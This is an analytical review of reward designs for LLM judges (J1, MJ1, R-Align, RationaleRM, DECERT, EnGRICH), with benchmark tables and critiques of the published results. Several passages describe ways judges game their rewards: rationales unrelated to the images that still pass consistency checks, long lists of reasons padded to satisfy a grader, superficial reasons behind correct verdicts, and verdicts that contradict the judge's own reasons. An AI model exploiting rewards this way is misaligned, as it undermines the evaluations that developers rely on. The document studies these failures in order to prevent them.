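| JudgeBench | One random order | 48.3 / 59.4 | 36.6 | 32.9 | 30.5 |
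| JudgeBench | Both orders | 63.1 / 51.4 | 42.0 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| JudgeBench | Consistency reward | 52.3 / 64.6 | 45.4 | 26.0 | 28.6 |

On PPE Correctness, showing each pair in both orders did not reduce flips compared with showing it in one random order. The consistency reward reduced them from 36.8% to 28.7%. The share of pairs the judge got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, but the share it got wrong in both also rose, from about 24% to 27%, and accuracy in a single order hardly changed.

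These results are consistent with each other, because if accuracy stays the same, the pairs that stop flipping must split equally between those judged correctly in both orders and those judged incorrectly in both. The judge became more stable but no better at telling which response was better, as one would expect from a reward that favours a fixed rule over random guessing.

The printed rows do not add up exactly. A flip means exactly one of the two verdicts is correct, so the flip rate should equal the sum of the two accuracies minus twice the share of cases where both verdicts are correct. For the judge trained on both orders, this gives 39.4%, but the printed rate is 36.8%. For the judge trained with the consistency reward, it gives 28.8%, which is almost the printed rate.

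Unreadable verdicts may explain the difference. If the researchers counted an unreadable verdict as wrong but not as a flip, the flip rate would leave out pairs with one correct and one unreadable verdict. The difference is largest for the untrained judge, which is also the most likely to break the format. Calculated from the accuracies, the share of pairs with no correct verdict rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, a bigger increase than the table suggests.

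A flip can also be useful, because developers who run a judge in both orders can discard the pairs on which its verdict changes, or send them to a person. Before the consistency reward, the verdicts that stayed the same after a swap were right 62% to 65% of the time, depending on which flip rate one uses. Afterwards they were right 62% of the time, so the reward reduced the number of pairs flagged as doubtful without making the verdicts on the remaining pairs more reliable.

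The JudgeBench results are much weaker evidence. The 3.4-point rise in position-consistent accuracy is 12 pairs out of 350, and the fall in flips is 6 pairs. Two J1 runs can differ by about 3 points on this benchmark by chance. The accuracy gap between the two orders also didn't shrink: accuracy was 11.7 points higher in the first order with the plain reward, and 12.3 points higher in the second with the consistency reward. Such a gap arises when the better response is more often in one position and the judge is biased towards one position, so the judge's bias seems to have reversed on these pairs.

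### J1's pointwise judge

A pointwise judge sees one response at a time, so it can't favour a response because of its position. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one on the same labelled pairs by splitting each pair into two prompts. The judge scores each response from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, and receives one point of reward if it scores the better response higher.

The table compares pairwise and pointwise judging on PPE Correctness. The multitask judge is a single model trained on both tasks. The last column is calculated by settling each tie with a coin toss.

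| Judge | Pairwise, average of the two orders | Pairwise, right in both | Pairwise flips | Pointwise, right | Pointwise ties | Pointwise with ties settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 72.6 | 61.2 | 21.9 | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 74.4 | 65.2 | 14.5 | 69.3 | 13.0 | 75.8 |
| Qwen 32B, multitask | 76.5 | 67.0 | 17.0 | 70.6 | 10.5 | 75.9 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that pointwise judging is better by position-consistent accuracy and that pairwise judging is better when each pair appears in one random order. Both findings depend on how cases where the judge is unsure are scored. A pointwise tie always counts as an error, whereas an unsure pairwise judge still picks a response and is right about half the time. When ties are broken at random, the two kinds of judge score within 1.4 points of each other at every model size.

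Averaging several scores also breaks ties. Averaging 32 scores per response raised the 70B pointwise judge's accuracy from 65.0% to 74.8%. A majority vote over 32 verdicts raised the 70B pairwise judge's accuracy only from 72.9% to 73.7%. Settling ties at random would account for about 7 points of the pointwise judge's 10-point gain, so the rest probably comes from averaging out noise in the scores.

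Training on both tasks helped overall. It reduced pointwise ties from 13.0% to 10.5% and raised pairwise accuracy by about two points. The pairwise flip rate rose from 14.5% to 17.0%, although the accuracies in the same rows imply a smaller increase, from 18.4% to 19.0%.

The pointwise reward depends only on the order of the two scores. Scores of 9 and 3 earn one point, and so do scores of 9.1 and 9.0. Scores that earn the reward can change in any way that keeps their order and still earn it. The change can differ from one question to the next, because the reward never compares responses to different questions.

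For example, a judge might score a correct answer 9 and an incorrect one 8 on an easy question, then score a correct answer 4 and an incorrect one 2 on a hard question. It earns full reward on both questions. But a developer who accepts every response that scores at least 6 would accept the wrong answer to the easy question and reject the right answer to the hard one.

How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N selection needs only the order of the scores within one question, which the judge learned. A pass mark works only if scores mean the same thing across questions. Training another model with GRPO depends on the spacing between scores as well as their order, because three responses scored 9, 8 and 1 get different advantages from three scored 9, 2 and 1.

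The reward also discourages ties, even when two responses seem equally good. Giving both an 8 matches neither label and so presumably earns nothing, while adding an arbitrary decimal to one of the scores earns half a point on average.

### MJ1: swapping the responses halfway through

In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) extended the idea to a judge that compares responses containing images. They wanted to stop the judge from choosing based on the text alone. By the time a model writes its final scores, after a long rationale, it gives the images little attention.

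MJ1 therefore writes its judgement in a fixed sequence. It describes the images, lists the claims in each response, checks those claims against its descriptions, compares the responses on a set of criteria, and gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10, with no ties allowed.

To test for position bias, the training program takes a finished judgement and swaps the two responses in the prompt, along with the labels A and B in the judge's descriptions, claims and checks. It then deletes the comparison and the scores and has the judge write them again. The reward, which Kumar and colleagues call a counterfactual consistency reward, is 1 if the judge still prefers the same response under its new label, and 0 otherwise.

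The total reward is this plus 1 point for a correct verdict and up to 0.2 for the right format. Output with no readable scores earns nothing. The judge writes 32 judgements of each item, and the program pools them with their 32 swapped versions in one group of 64. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. It skips any item on which all 32 original verdicts are wrong.

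This procedure avoids J1's matching problem, because every judgement has its own swapped version, and it takes less compute than writing a second full judgement. But it tests only the last two stages. If the judge always describes the first response's image more favourably, the swap moves that description to the second position along with the response, and the new scores will probably favour it there. If they do, the preferred position changes from first to second and the judge earns the point, even though position bias decided the verdict.

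The rewards also differ in how they treat stable mistakes. J1 earns nothing for a pair it gets wrong in both orders. MJ1's check, as Kumar and colleagues describe it, compares the two preferences with each other, not with the label, so a stable wrong verdict earns 1 point. A correct verdict that fails to reverse when the order is swapped also earns 1 point. The following values leave out the format reward.

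| Judge | J1's both-orders reward | MJ1's combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flips a coin | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Follows an arbitrary fixed rule about the content | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Right in both orders | 1 | 2 |

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They use the term "consistency theater" for when a judge writes coherent text unrelated to the images and still reverses its preference correctly. They argue that this would be difficult because the judge must write its descriptions before giving a verdict, but they do not claim to have ruled it out. But descriptions written first can still be inaccurate, and a judge can follow a rule such as preferring the longer response without describing the images at all.

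MJ1, trained from a Qwen model that uses 3 billion parameters for each token, scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a set of 4,000 pairs. The untrained model scored 58.5% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.3%, so MJ1's lead over Gemini is within sampling error. MJ1 also beat the untrained model by 16 points on conversations that mix text and images, a category missing from its training data.

These results don't isolate the effect of the consistency reward, because Kumar and colleagues report no benchmark result for a judge trained without it. MJ1 also learned by imitating written judgements, and its training rewarded correct verdicts on about 70,000 labelled examples. Any of these three parts of the training could account for the improvement.

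The direct evidence for the consistency reward comes from the training batches. Before Kumar and colleagues added it, the judge picked response A about twice as often as response B, though the labels were balanced. A judge that picks A two thirds of the time when it sees every pair in both orders must change its verdict with the order on at least a third of the pairs. After they added the reward, the judge picked A and B nearly equally often, so the overall preference for A had largely disappeared. This doesn't establish how stable the individual verdicts became, because a judge choosing at random would also pick A about half the time.

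Two further experiments used the untrained model. In the first, the fixed sequence of stages raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. Each test had 500 pairs, so each difference would have a standard error of about 3 points if the errors were independent, and the second gain could easily be due to chance.

In the second, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge the correct images, images from other examples, or a blank grey square. Consistency was highest with the correct images and lowest with the wrong ones. They take this as evidence that the consistency reward measures how well the reasoning matches the images. The grey square result counts against that interpretation, because the judge was more consistent with no picture than with a wrong one, so part of its consistency did not come from the images.

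### Agreement without labels

MJ1's consistency point needs no label, but its reward for correct verdicts still does. Some researchers train models on agreement alone. *SeRL* (2025) has a model answer the same question several times and rewards each answer 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. *JURY-RL* (2026) distinguishes this from methods that compare a model's answers across differently worded versions of a question, where the majority answer to one version can serve as the label for another. For a pairwise judge, the obvious second version is the same pair of responses in swapped order.

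The next table shows what various judges would score under these rewards. The coin's score under the majority reward assumes eight judgements per pair.

| Judge | Matches its own majority | Agrees across both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 1 |
| Always wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Always picks the first response | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks the longer response | 1 | 1 |
| Flips a coin | 0.64 | 0.5 |

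A judge that always gives the same verdict matches its own majority vote every time, so GRPO gives it no signal to change. Comparing its verdicts across both orders of the two responses catches a judge that always picks the same position, but not one that prefers the worse response in both orders. A pointwise judge that calls every response "correct" also earns full reward, and the order check can't be applied because the judge sees only one response at a time.

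The majority reward mostly makes a judge more likely to repeat the verdict it already gives most often. Training therefore makes the judge more consistently correct on pairs it usually gets right. But if six of eight verdicts on a pair are wrong, the majority acts as a wrong label, and training moves the judge towards giving the wrong verdict every time.

Accuracy may then rise or fall, depending on how the judge's errors are distributed across pairs. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time on 70 of 100 pairs and 30% of the time on the other 30, for an overall accuracy of 65%. If training makes it always give the verdict it initially gave most often for each pair, accuracy rises to 70%. Now suppose it is right 90% of the time on 50 pairs and 40% of the time on the other 50. Accuracy again starts at 65%, but the same training lowers it to 50%. The reward rises to 1 in both cases, so it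 can't be used to detect the drop in accuracy.

Chance also affects which verdict wins. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes majority-vote training as a race between the leading answers whose outcome is random even when each update is small. A judge that is evenly split on a pair may produce five wrong verdicts and three correct ones in an early group. The update from that group makes the wrong verdict more likely to win the next vote.

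Nevertheless, these rewards have improved models that answer mathematics questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared three rewards on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer raised its score by 1.5 points, compared with 4.5 for matching the consensus of other models and 5.5 for matching the answer key. The paper attributes this to a model's majority answer repeating its systematic errors, not all of which other models share.

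Consulting other models is not always better, though. In another experiment in the same paper, rewarding the model for matching its own majority raised its score by 9.0 points, and rewarding it for matching the consensus raised it by 8.5. In the first experiment, both rewards also slightly lowered scores on two other benchmarks.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests why a reward with many errors can still work. Errors that push the model in unrelated directions tend to cancel out when training averages over the many items in a batch, but errors that share a common direction accumulate. The paper also notes that researchers have not settled when label-free training works.

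None of these experiments trained a judge, and there are two reasons to expect worse results from judges. First, a mathematics question has many possible wrong answers, so the correct answer can win the vote with 40% of the samples if the wrong ones are scattered. A pairwise judge has only one possible wrong verdict, so if 40% of its verdicts on a pair are right, the majority verdict is wrong. Second, preferences for a position or for longer responses push many verdicts in the same direction, so these errors would accumulate. A panel of different judges helps only to the extent that its members don't share those preferences.

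J1's results suggest that a pairwise judge might gain little accuracy from being trained to match its own majority verdict. The majority of 32 verdicts from the 70B judge was right on 73.7% of PPE Correctness, compared with 72.9% for a single verdict, so reproducing that majority perfectly on those pairs would raise accuracy by 0.8 points. The judge's verdicts would also be far more consistent, but a grader's self-consistency barely predicts how useful it is for training another model.

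## R-Align and RationaleRM: correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can pick the better response whichever order the two are shown in and still give a bad reason for its choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze in the middle of a presentation. Response A sympathises and offers three bulleted pieces of advice. Response B describes the physiology of anxiety and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly prefers A, but its stated reason is that bullet points are easier to scan. The reference explanation is that A is kind and B is cold.

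The binary correctness reward gives this judgement the maximum score. A model later trained on the judge's verdicts could raise its reward by adding bullet points to its responses without making them kinder.

### Measuring spurious correctness

Lai and colleagues at StepFun and Tsinghua University call this problem spurious correctness. They define it as the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose rationale misses the reason in a reference explanation. If a judge is right on 75% of pairs and 40% of those verdicts are spurious, it gives the right verdict for the reference reason on 45% of pairs.

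A meta-verifier decides whether a rationale passes, as in DeepSeekMath-V2 for proofs. The meta-verifier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reads the reference and identifies what decided the comparison, such as a calculation error. It passes the judge's rationale only if the rationale names that factor. A rationale fails if it cites tone when the reference cites arithmetic, or if it is vague, such as "A is more detailed". The measure therefore counts incomplete reasons as spurious, along with wrong ones.

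Gemini also wrote the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written reviews, it merged three reviews of each pair of responses into one explanation. RewardBench2 and the human-preference half of PPE have only labels, so Lai and colleagues told Gemini which response had won and asked it to explain why.

Judges with similar accuracy differ widely in their rates of spurious correctness. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5 with reasoning is right on 76.0% of pairs and has a spurious correctness rate of 11.7%, while RRM-32B is right on 74.7% and has a rate of 59.0%.

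### Paying for the verdict and the reason together

R-Align gives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and the rationale passes the meta-verifier, and 0 otherwise. Gemini is too expensive to call throughout training, so GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, grades the rationales against Gemini's references. Lai and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, to train two sizes of Qwen3 separately with this reward and with the binary correctness reward, using the same data and settings. The table gives accuracy and spurious correctness in percent.

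| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy | HelpSteer3 spurious | RewardBench2 accuracy | RewardBench2 spurious | PPE Preference accuracy | PPE Preference spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 82.7 | 24.6 | 62.2 | 45.2 |
| 8B, binary reward | 72.9 | 44.6 | 89.2 | 25.9 | 63.7 | 47.4 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 89.8 | 21.7 | 63.6 | 34.9 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 87.9 | 20.1 | 65.2 | 36.9 |
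| 14B, binary reward | 75.5 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 29.0 | 65.7 | 45.7 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 92.0 | 14.6 | 65.7 | 26.9 |

Training the 14B judge with the binary reward made it slightly more accurate but made its reasons clearly worse. On RewardBench2, the share of pairs for which it gave both the correct verdict and the reference reason fell from 70.2% to 62.5%. R-Align raised this share to 78.5%.

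For the 8B judge, the binary reward changed spurious correctness by about two points at most, with a slight decrease on HelpSteer3. Lai and colleagues conclude that rewarding only verdicts encourages superficial shortcuts, but their evidence for this comes from the 14B judge.

R-Align's reward makes guessing less rewarding, because a correct verdict gets nothing unless the rationale also names the decisive factor. On easy items, where every verdict is correct, the reward still provides a learning signal by separating good rationales from bad ones. It provides no signal on items where the judge never finds the reference reason, because all attempts score 0 even if some verdicts are right.

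A judge can easily earn this reward by writing a long list of reasons. The meta-verifier checks whether the decisive factor appears in the rationale, and it is told to reject invented reasons but not those that are true but unimportant. In the presentation example, a judge that mentions the bullet points, the length, the tone and every other visible difference would probably pass, whatever its verdict depended on.

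### Policies trained on these judges

Lai and colleagues then tested whether a judge's bad reasons matter when it is used to train another model, called the policy. They compared RRM-32B with the untrained Qwen3-14B because the two have nearly equal accuracy: 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE Preference. RRM-32B's spurious correctness is much higher on all three benchmarks.

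Each judge trained a copy of Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with one that another model had written in advance. The policy received +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. An answer much longer than the prepared one also received −1, to stop the policy from winning just by writing more.

The reward rose steadily under both judges. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Judges with equal benchmark accuracy therefore did not train equally good policies. Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to spurious correctness, but this comparison can't establish that, because the judges differ in size and training as well as in their reasons.

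The judges from the controlled comparison provide better evidence. The next table shows how a Qwen3-8B policy performed after training with each judge. AIME25 is a mathematics competition, Arena-Hard v2 tests difficult open-ended requests, and IFBench tests how well a model follows precise instructions. The last column averages these three with five other benchmarks.

| Judge that trained the policy | AIME25 | Arena-Hard v2 | IFBench | Average of eight |
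|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 67.6 | 26.5 | 32.0 | 53.9 |
| 8B, untrained | 64.8 | 46.6 | 35.0 | 58.1 |
| 8B, binary reward | 58.3 | 53.1 | 30.3 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 64.2 | 59.5 | 26.9 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 64.1 | 51.0 | 29.6 | 59.1 |
| 14B, binary reward | 64.8 | 55.9 | 31.6 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 67.2 | 60.2 | 31.6 | 61.7 |

At both sizes, the R-Align judge produced a policy that scored about two points higher on average than the policy from the judge trained on verdicts alone. The gain is largest on open-ended requests, but the policy from the 8B R-Align judge follows precise instructions worse than any other in the table, including the one it started from.

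Spurious correctness explains less of the other results. Training with the binary reward made the 14B judge's reasons much worse, but the policy trained with that judge was no worse than the one trained with the untrained 14B judge. At 8B, the judge's reasons barely changed, and the policy was half a point worse. Both differences between policies are small enough to be due to chance.

Lai and colleagues also find that a judge's share of judgements with both the right verdict and the right reason correlates with its policy's performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for verdict accuracy. Most of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. For the six trained policies in the table, the correlations (calculated here from the published scores) are 0.81 to 0.92 for the combined measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy, which are too close to distinguish with so few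 policies.

The published correlations also give a rough estimate of the RRM-32B policy's score. Five of the six fit an average of about 54.8, slightly above the starting policy's 53.9. Unless Lai and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint to calculate the correlations, the collapse erased most of the gains from training but did not leave the policy worse than it began.

### RationaleRM: multiplying the two rewards

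R-Align's pass-or-fail grade does not measure how many of the relevant reasons a judge finds. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present RationaleRM, which rewards the judge in proportion to how much its reasons overlap with a checklist of human reasons.

GPT-5 splits the human reviews in HelpSteer3 into checklists of separate points, leaving out vague praise. One item asks for advertisements under 100 characters for a product called Tips. Its checklist has four points: response A omits the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly prefer B. By Wang and colleagues' count, o3 finds three of the four points and o3-mini finds none. o3-mini praises B for its emoji and for a heading that claims the advertisements are under 100 characters, without counting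 the characters.

In training, the judge lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another model matches the list to the checklist, and no reason may match more than one point, so a single broad remark can't earn credit several times. The rationale reward is the average precision of the list,

rationale reward = (sum of the precision at each matching reason) / (number of points on the checklist),

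where the precision at a reason is the share of reasons up to and including it that match. Suppose the checklist has four points and the judge's first and third reasons match. The precisions are 1 and 2/3, so the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the second and third reasons match instead, it is (1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29.

The total reward is the rationale reward multiplied by 1 for a correct verdict or by 0 for a wrong one.

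Average precision rewards putting the important reasons first, but adding more reasons at the end generally doesn't lower the score. A fourth reason would raise the score from 0.42 to 0.60 if it matched and leave it unchanged if it didn't. This gives the judge an incentive to keep listing reasons. Wang and colleagues allow only a fixed number of reasons, such as five, when they test judges, but they set no limit in training.

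When all the verdicts in a group are correct, GRPO can magnify small differences in reward. If half the lists earn 0.40 and half earn 0.42, dividing by the standard deviation turns the rewards into advantages of −1 and +1, which are as large as when half the verdicts are right and half are wrong. A difference of 0.02 could easily be an error by the matching model.

#### The controlled gains

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 judges with the product reward and with the verdict reward alone, using the same pipeline.

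| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | Verdict × rationale | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | Verdict × rationale | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The gains on JudgeBench are 9.1 and 6.3 points, or 32 and 22 pairs out of 350. They are much larger than the 3 points or so by which two J1 runs might differ by chance. JudgeBench scores only the verdicts, so the gains don't depend on anyone's opinion of the rationales. However, part of the gains may come from one judge having more information than the other, since the checklists contain human knowledge about each pair that the labels lack.

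Training on verdicts alone again made the judge's reasons worse. Their overlap with the human checklists fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and on a separate set of creative-writing pairs from 23.9% to 16.8%. The product reward raised overlap from 25.1% to 37.2%, but on the creative-writing pairs only from 23.9% to 25.3%, so outside the training data it mostly prevented the decline.

The two judges earned almost the same reward for verdicts throughout training, so the difference between them was not visible in that reward. Wang and colleagues found it by labelling the flaws in individual reasons. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% under the verdict reward but fell to 0.05% under the product reward. This suggests that the rise in spurious correctness in R-Align's 14B judge may also have come largely from vaguer rationales, since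 R-Align's meta-verifier fails those too.

Wang and colleagues call the problem "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually means that a model behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Their experiments don't test for this, and a judge can start giving superficial reasons simply because the reward doesn't depend on its reasons.

The 30B judge with the product reward also did better than its counterpart when used to train a policy. Its policy scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, compared with 62.0% for its counterpart's policy. On the hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

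#### Rewarding only the rationale

Wang and colleagues also tried removing the verdict from the reward. The judge then wrote verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

This happens because GRPO gives the verdict the same advantage as the rest of the judgement. If the reward depends only on the list of reasons, a list that favours response A gets the same reward whether the verdict is A or B. Training then strengthens whichever verdict happened to follow a good list. Wang and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, but a contradictory verdict neither raises nor lowers the reward. Multiplying by the verdict reward restores the connection between the reasons and the verdict, at least on pairs with correct labels.

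### Whose reasons are they?

The main objection to R-Align is that one strong model, Gemini, both wrote the reference reasons and graded agreement with them on the benchmarks. A different model did the grading in training, but Gemini still wrote most of the references. A judge could therefore earn the reward by learning to explain preferences the way Gemini does.

Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest spurious correctness of any model tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench2 and 1.6% on PPE Preference. These rates illustrate the problem because they mainly mean that Gemini gives the same reason for a verdict whether it chose the winner itself or was told which response won.

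The references are weakest where Gemini had only a label to explain. When Gemini judged the PPE Preference pairs itself, it disagreed with the human label on 37.3% of them, so the references for those pairs justify a verdict it did not reach on its own. Its instructions were to look for material differences first and, if it found none, to justify the label by tone, brevity or formatting, which means a reference could give bullet points as the real reason for the label.

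Lai and colleagues offer two replies. First, they had people grade 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 against the references, and Gemini's grades matched the human ones with an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 combines the share of Gemini's passes that people also passed with the share of people's passes that Gemini also passed.) For comparison, a grader that passed everything would have an F1 of about 0.75, since about 60% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 pass. The result supports Gemini as a grader, but the people took the references as given, so it doesn't test whether the references are right.

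GPT-OSS-120B, the grader used in training, does less well by the same calculation. Its F1 against Gemini's grades on RewardBench2 is 0.91. If about 80% of the rationales in that test deserved to pass, as with Qwen3-14B, a grader that passed everything would score 0.89.

Their other reply is that strong models from different companies tend to agree with the references, which suggests that most pairs have an objectively decisive reason. GPT-5 with reasoning has lower spurious correctness than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks, so the measure isn't simply detecting Google's style. But Wang and colleagues found that even the best models recover only about 40% of the points on human checklists. Finding every point is harder than finding the decisive one, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Both would also be consistent with strong models agreeing with each other more than with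 people.

The improvements in verdict accuracy and in the policies are better evidence for R-Align than the fall in spurious correctness, because they don't depend on Gemini's grades. But they don't show whether the reward itself was responsible. Lai and colleagues did not compare R-Align with a judge that simply imitated Gemini's explanations, which might have improved too.

### DECERT: checking whether the reasons support the verdict

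A valid rationale can differ from the reference, and one that resembles the reference can still rely on a false claim. For this reason, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) drop the reference in *Judging the Justification*. Their method, DECERT, scores the rationale from 0 to 1 on three questions about whether it is a good argument for its own verdict.

**Soundness** means that the claims are true and the conclusions follow from them. A language model checks each claim against the two responses. A conclusion can score no higher than the weakest claim it depends on.

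**Coverage** measures whether the rationale addresses the important differences between the responses. Another model reads the request and the responses, but not the rationale, and lists up to six important issues. The score is the weighted share of those issues that the rationale addresses with sound claims.

**Decision support** measures whether the verified conclusions together justify the verdict. Each criterion has a fixed weight. For code and science questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If the rationale establishes nothing about a criterion, that criterion counts against the verdict, because it might favour the other response.

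The rationale's quality score is the cube root of the product of these scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the question is how long light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly answers 6.62 hours. Response B makes a conversion error and answers about five minutes. Two judgements rank A above B, but in one of them B's answer is described as "factually correct", with only its presentation criticised. This flawed judgement scores 0.23 for soundness, 0.50 for coverage and 1.00 for decision support, which combine to 0.49. The judgement that identifies the conversion error scores 0.98.

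DECERT's decision-support formula has the questionable side effect of favouring rationales that address every criterion, and ones in which the winner is better on all of them. Suppose a rationale proves only that response B's answer is wrong. Correctness contributes +0.40 and the three unaddressed criteria contribute −0.60, so the margin is −0.20 and the score is (1 − 0.20)/2 = 0.40, even though a wrong answer might well be enough to decide the comparison. The score rises to 0.70 if the rationale adds that the responses tie on everything else, and to 1 if it establishes that A is better on everything.

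DECERT doesn't use these scores as a reinforcement learning reward. For each pair, Sun and colleagues collect three judgements from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They rank them by

(verdict correctness + 0.5 × rationale quality) / 1.5,

which places every correct verdict above every wrong one. The judge first imitates the best judgements, then learns by DPO to prefer the best to the worst. When all eight verdicts are correct, the best and worst rationales still form a pair if their quality differs by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 DPO pairs are of this kind.

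DECERT raised RM-Bench accuracy from 63.3% to 67.0% for a Llama 8B judge and from 73.5% to 76.2% for Qwen3-8B, compared with training on the same data by verdict alone. On JudgeBench, position-consistent accuracy rose by 3.5 and 3.7 points, which is 12 or 13 pairs and could be chance. The Qwen judge also beat R-Align's 8B judge by 3.4 points on each benchmark. But Sun and colleagues' verdict-only judge already matched R-Align's, so much of that lead is unrelated to scoring rationales.

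The reasons themselves improved on tests that weren't part of DECERT's training. The judge's score against RationaleRM's human checklists rose from 0.206 to 0.262, although DECERT uses no human reasons. Sun and colleagues also edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact. The Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5% before training. This test gives better evidence of well-founded reasons than agreement with any reference does, because a judge that recites stock explanations would fail it.

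DECERT still depends on models' opinions about what matters. Sun and colleagues compared its issue lists with human annotations on 500 items. GPT-4o-mini, the model they used, found 29% of the human issues, and 32% of the issues it listed matched a human one. GPT-4o found hardly more. The coverage score therefore measures agreement with a list that overlaps little with the issues people noticed. The checks on truth and consistency work better. The soundness score fell noticeably for 90.5% of rationales with fabricated evidence, and the decision support score for 95.5% of rationales with a reversed verdict. However, the combined score also fell for about a fifth of rationales to which Sun and colleagues had added only true but irrelevant details.

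### EnGRICH: extending human reasons to unlabelled pairs

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps human reasons as the standard but aims to require fewer of them. Of its 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 have human critiques and the rest have only a preference label.

A language model turns each human critique into a list of key points. A second model, the rubric generator, learns to write such lists from the request and the two responses alone, so it can also write them for pairs without a critique. A third model then labels each key point as matched, missing or misstated in the judge's rationale. With m matched, u missing and e misstated points, the rationale score is

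q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

Misstating a point lowers q more than omitting it, but this discourages guessing only mildly. If a judge has matched two of four points and missed one, omitting the fourth gives q = 0.67, getting it right gives 0.86, and getting it wrong gives 0.57. Attempting it therefore raises the expected q whenever the chance of success is above one in three. False claims about anything outside the list do not lower q.

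The judge receives 1 + λq for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a broken format, where λ sets the weight of the rationale. The table compares this reward with the others on a pair with four reference points. "Two of the four" means that the judge lists two of those points first and misstates nothing.

| Judgement | Binary | R-Align | RationaleRM | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, all four points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |
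| Correct verdict, two of the four | 1 | 1 if they include the decisive one | 0.5 | 1 + 0.67λ |
| Correct verdict, none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict, all four points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Align and RationaleRM give a correct verdict no more reward than a wrong one if its reason doesn't match the reference. That is harsh when the reason is valid but missing from the reference. EnGRICH still rewards the verdict in that case, so an incomplete list of key points does less harm, but a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason also keeps most of its reward when λ is small. EnGRICH also subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps tiny differences between rationales from becoming large advantages.

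If every verdict in a group is wrong, the judge revises one of its attempts, given the key points and its mistakes but not the label. If the revision reaches the correct verdict, it replaces the original, so the group provides a learning signal.

Li and colleagues tested the judges on seven benchmarks. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
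| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Binary reward, all 60,000 pairs | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RationaleRM's rewards, 12,000 pairs | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| EnGRICH, all 60,000 pairs | 69.2 | 70.3 |

RationaleRM's method needs human reasons, so it could use only a fifth of the data, and it did no better than plain verdict rewards did on the full set. A developer with many labels and few critiques may therefore gain as much from the extra labels as from human reasons. This result is consistent with that of Wang and colleagues, who gave both of their judges the same pairs.

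In ablations on the 12B judge, EnGRICH's gain in verdict accuracy appeared only when the rubric generator kept learning alongside the judge. When Li and colleagues scored rationales only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, average accuracy was 67.4%, the same as with the binary reward. When they scored rationales on all pairs but stopped training the rubric generator after its initial training, it was 66.7%. These averages are calculated from the published results.

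On pairs without critiques, that further learning depends on the preference labels. A list of key points earns more reward if rationales with correct verdicts score higher against it than those with wrong ones. The most direct way to earn that reward is to include a key point that names the better response, which would show the answer to a judge revising a failed attempt. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check a sample of the lists and found that further training made them more accurate. That check would not rule out the shortcut, because "A is the better response" is an accurate key point when A is better.

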